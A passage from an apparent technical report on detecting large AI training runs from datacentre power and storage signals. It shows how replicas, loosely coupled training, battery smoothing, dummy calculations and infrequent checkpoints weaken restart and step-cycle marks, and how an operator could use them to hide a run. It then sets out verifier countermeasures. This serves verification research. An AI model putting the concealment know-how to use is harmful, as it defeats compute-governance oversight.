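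With these timings, a meter would record a stall of one and a half to three minutes, a few minutes at about eleven-twelfths of normal power, and a second stall of up to 100 seconds, instead of one ten-minute drop. One-minute averages would be enough to show both stalls. A verifier who knew about the method could even treat the reduced power between them as a sign of training with replicas, since a failed inference server would not make the others stop twice.

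The job still writes durable checkpoints in case the whole system has to restart, but the returning replica reads its state from other servers. For a model with two trillion parameters, that state would be about 28 terabytes, and copying it within one 20-second step would require 1.4 terabytes per second. A device on the storage links would not detect any of this traffic.

Meta is still looking for the best number of replicas and has so far settled on 10 to 20. Using many small replicas limits the loss from each fault, but every replica needs enough memory for the complete state. In tests on 256 processors, repeatedly removing replicas did not noticeably harm the finished model. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that this result may not hold at full scale.

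### Training in loosely coupled groups

DiLoCo, a method from Google, goes further by letting groups of processors train separate copies of a model for many steps before combining their changes. In earlier versions, all the groups still waited for one another at each exchange, but Decoupled DiLoCo removes that wait. Each group, called a learner, is a smaller synchronous job with its own data. At every step, each learner sends one of the model's 24 fragments to a set of ordinary servers and receives another. The servers combine the versions that arrive in time and can proceed with only one learner's version. The learners keep training during the exchange.

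In a simulation by Douillard and colleagues, 1.2 million chips split into eight learners spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for elastic training. At least one learner was working at all times. The models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones on text and image tests. However, the failures were simulated, the largest model had 9 billion parameters, and the experiments used only thousands of chips. Douillard and colleagues also cite Covenant-72B, a 2026 project that trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

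With eight equal learners, a fault stops only an eighth of the processors. The learners' training steps also drift out of sync. If their timing is independent, their power swings partly cancel, and the combined swing is typically 1/√8, or 35 per cent, of what one synchronous job would produce. A meter at the grid connection would therefore record much weaker cycles and no cluster-wide stalls.

A meter on a single learner would still record an ordinary, smaller training job. Dividing Llama 3's 16,384 processors into eight learners would leave 2,048 in each, with about one unexpected failure a day. If the learners were in different buildings, each building would appear to contain a medium-sized run, and a verifier would have to discover that the runs were connected.

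Loose coupling makes the storage mark larger. The learners have different weights and optimizer states between exchanges, unlike data-parallel replicas, so each learner in Decoupled DiLoCo saves its own. Eight learners training a 405-billion-parameter model would write about 45 terabytes per checkpoint instead of 5.67. Douillard and colleagues expect to need these checkpoints only after extreme failures, so an operator might save them less often.

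### Batteries and artificial work

Power smoothing leaves the training job alone and changes what a meter records. Jensen and colleagues cite estimates that large clusters can shed 80 to 95 per cent of their load in fractions of a second. Their EasyRider unit, which sits between a rack and the building's power distribution, contains a filter for the fastest changes and a battery for slower ones. The battery charges when the rack's demand falls and discharges when it rises. If *R* is the rack's power and *G* is the power drawn from the building, their control equation makes *G* change at the rate

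β × (*R* − *G*)

where β is 0.1 per second in the prototype. After a drop of size *d* that has lasted *t* seconds, the power drawn from the building has fallen by

*d* × (1 − exp(−β × *t*))

The table applies this to an 80 per cent drop at the rack.

| Length of the drop | Largest fall recorded outside the rack |
|---|---|
| 0.45 seconds | 3.5% |
| 6 seconds | 36% |
| 30 seconds | 76% |
| 1 minute | 80% |
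| 10 minutes | 80% |

EasyRider therefore almost removes a one-second step cycle, the signal the detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* looks for. A 20-second cycle would keep about 30 per cent of its swing. The power drops from fault restarts and long blocking saves would be just as deep but would begin and end more gradually. Hiding a ten-minute restart completely would take far more storage. For the 28-megawatt drop in Jensen and colleagues' example, the batteries would have to absorb 4.7 megawatt-hours.

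The EasyRider prototype supplies only 10 kilowatts, about a fifth of what one of Meta's current racks needs. It cost about $3,500, and Jensen and colleagues estimate that at the same cost per watt, the equipment would add less than 1.25 per cent to the price of a modern AI rack. They also report that a short test used 19 per cent less energy with EasyRider than with software that keeps processors artificially busy. Much of that saving came from avoiding the software's warm-up period, so it would probably be smaller over a run of several weeks.

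Meta has used the software approach on a much larger scale. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. A small program continuously runs dummy calculations on every processor and reduces them when they start to delay the real work. It can draw nearly 800 watts per processor, or about 66 megawatts across the site, and slows training by less than 3 per cent. The paper reports that the program completely removed the power pulses of a training job that spanned the region's data centers.

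The program is designed to fill the pauses in which processors exchange data. It should also fill a short pause for a checkpoint, but it is less certain to fill the pause during a fault restart. The operator turns the program on with a setting in the job's software environment, so it may stop when the job crashes.

Dummy calculations also complicate the energy accounts that Baker and colleagues propose. These calculations use electricity without producing any declared result, and a verifier could not distinguish them from hidden work using power readings alone.

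### What it costs to save rarely

Asynchronous and in-memory saving can shorten the pauses, but data still reaches global storage unless the operator copies checkpoints there less often. The amount of training work lost by copying less often depends on how often a failure destroys the newer copy inside a server.

If 5 per cent of Llama 3's failures destroyed a local checkpoint copy, as Lockwood suggests, one such loss occurred every 62 hours on average. The 5 per cent is his interpretation, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* sorts interruptions by cause and has no category for lost local copies. If instead each of the 32 stops for unplanned server maintenance had destroyed a copy, losses would have occurred about every 40 hours.

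If drains are *D* hours apart and losses are *L* hours apart, the job repeats roughly *D*/(2*L*) of its work, by the same reasoning as in the Young/Daly rule.

| Time between drains | Work lost if *L* is 62 hours | Work lost if *L* is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 6 hours | 4.8% | 7.5% |
| 24 hours | 19% | 30% |

Few commercial operators would give up a fifth of a large run to avoid writing a few terabytes a day. At the same failure rate, a job on 100,000 processors would lose a local copy every ten hours. Only about one day in eleven would pass without a loss, so daily drains would be unworkable.

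Keeping checkpoint copies in other servers' memory changes this calculation. Suppose that only a building-wide power failure, once a month, could destroy every copy. An operator that drained checkpoints to storage once a day would then lose about 1.7 per cent of its work. It could reasonably accept that loss to reduce storage traffic, and a verifier would find one write burst a day instead of one every ten minutes, the median in Lockwood's 2026 data.

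Developers have other reasons to save more often than that. ByteDance, for example, needs a fresh checkpoint every few hours to test its unfinished models. Peers' copies also don't protect against corrupted calculations, because every copy receives the same updates. Salpekar and colleagues traced one such error to 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, that had suddenly become enormous. Investigating numerical errors took several hours to several days. To undo an error discovered that late, a developer needs a durable checkpoint from before it happened.

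### When a mark is missing

How much a missing mark says about a site depends on how many operators use these methods.

| Method | What it weakens | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Spare servers | Length of restarts | Routine at Meta and ByteDance |
| Elastic training | Length and depth of restarts | Google, for Gemini 2.5 |
| Recovery from peers' memory | Storage reads after a fault | Google, since the first Gemini models |
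| Replicas that fail separately | Length and depth of restarts | Meta, in one short test on 98,000 processors |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Cluster-wide stalls and restarts | Experiments on models of up to 9 billion parameters |
| EasyRider | Step cycles and short pauses | A 10-kilowatt prototype |
| Dummy calculations | Step cycles and probably short pauses | Meta's 150-megawatt site |

The methods in use at the largest scale mostly shorten stalls or hide brief ones. No production run in the table has eliminated restarts, but developers publish little about their newest clusters, so these methods may be more widespread than public evidence indicates.

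Better fault tolerance would also not remove restarts that operators choose to make. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual interruptions on ByteDance's platform in three months, mainly to improve the code or try new settings. Of the company's two jobs on 9,600 processors, one restarted for code or data changes every four or five days, and the other about once a day. Llama 3's training had 47 planned interruptions, at nearly the same rate as the second job. *TrainMover* (2024) points out that operators can prepare for planned interruptions because they know about them in advance. A verifier should expect these restarts to be shorter than those after a fault, and possibly to affect one replica at a time.

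If a fraction *q* of large training runs would leave no mark on the verifier's meters, finding no mark reduces the odds of training by a factor of at most 1/*q*. A conventional run of Llama 3's size has about a 0.4 per cent chance of going a week without a restart, even if faults come in groups of ten. If the verifier initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of training, a week with no recognisable restart lowers it to 0.1 per cent. If half of all runs now restart without a recognisable drop in power, the same observation lowers it only to 11 per cent.

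An operator that wants to hide a run can choose methods that make *q* much larger but are somewhat less efficient, and it can give an innocent explanation for each. Utilities such as Southern Company limit power swings. Spares and peer recovery save money, and less frequent writes reduce the load on storage. Smoothing equipment and infrequent checkpoints are therefore poor evidence of concealment, and a rule that treated them as suspicious would mostly flag companies that run their clusters well.

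### How a verifier could respond

A verifier can avoid the effect of a battery by measuring power between the battery and the processors. If the battery serves the whole site, meters at the racks are enough. An EasyRider unit would require a meter on the rack's side of the unit, because meters at the distribution panels or main switchboard would measure a power draw that the unit has already smoothed. Nvidia's GB300 racks contain capacitors that smooth changes lasting up to 60 milliseconds, which is too short to hide most stalls.

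Some of the necessary sensors already exist. The power supplies in Meta's racks average their readings over one second, and Meta's monitoring system collects a value every few seconds. These readings overestimate consumption, but a verifier looking for restarts or long saves needs their timing more than their exact level. The readings would be too infrequent to show one-second step cycles. A verifier who distrusts the operator would also need to secure or replace the sensors.

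Dummy calculations run on the same chips as the training job, so a power meter can't separate the two wherever it is placed. A verifier would need protected counters on the chips or measurements of network traffic instead. The verifier could also ask why the operator is running dummy calculations, since an inference service, whose replicas don't stall together, has much less need for them than a training job. The agreement could require the operator to switch them off at times the verifier chooses. On a site that only serves users, this should produce no large synchronized swings, though the verifier would still need to confirm that the calculations were off.

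Declared schedules would help at sites where some training is allowed. The operator would list its smoothing equipment, the expected times of saves and planned restarts, and the number of replicas, and would report each fault soon after it happened. The verifier could then look for a drop of one-twelfth instead of a complete stop, or for one large write a day instead of many. If a declared save produced no traffic on the storage links, the verifier could ask where the data went. A schedule helps less at a site that claims not to train at all, where the verifier can only check that no unexplained events occur.

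For loosely coupled training, the links between groups may be the best place to measure. Sending one of 24 fragments of a 405-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per value moves about 34 gigabytes per step, or 5.4 gigabytes per second in each direction with 6.2-second steps. This is far less than conventional training needs, but about 64,000 times the 85 kilobytes per second of token traffic that Scher and Thiergart estimate for inference on 128 chips. Their proposal to restrict the connections between groups could therefore still work, because one fragment would take more than four days to send at the inference rate. Douillard and colleagues found almost no loss of quality when they compressed the exchanged updates to four bits per value, but even then a fragment would take more than a day.
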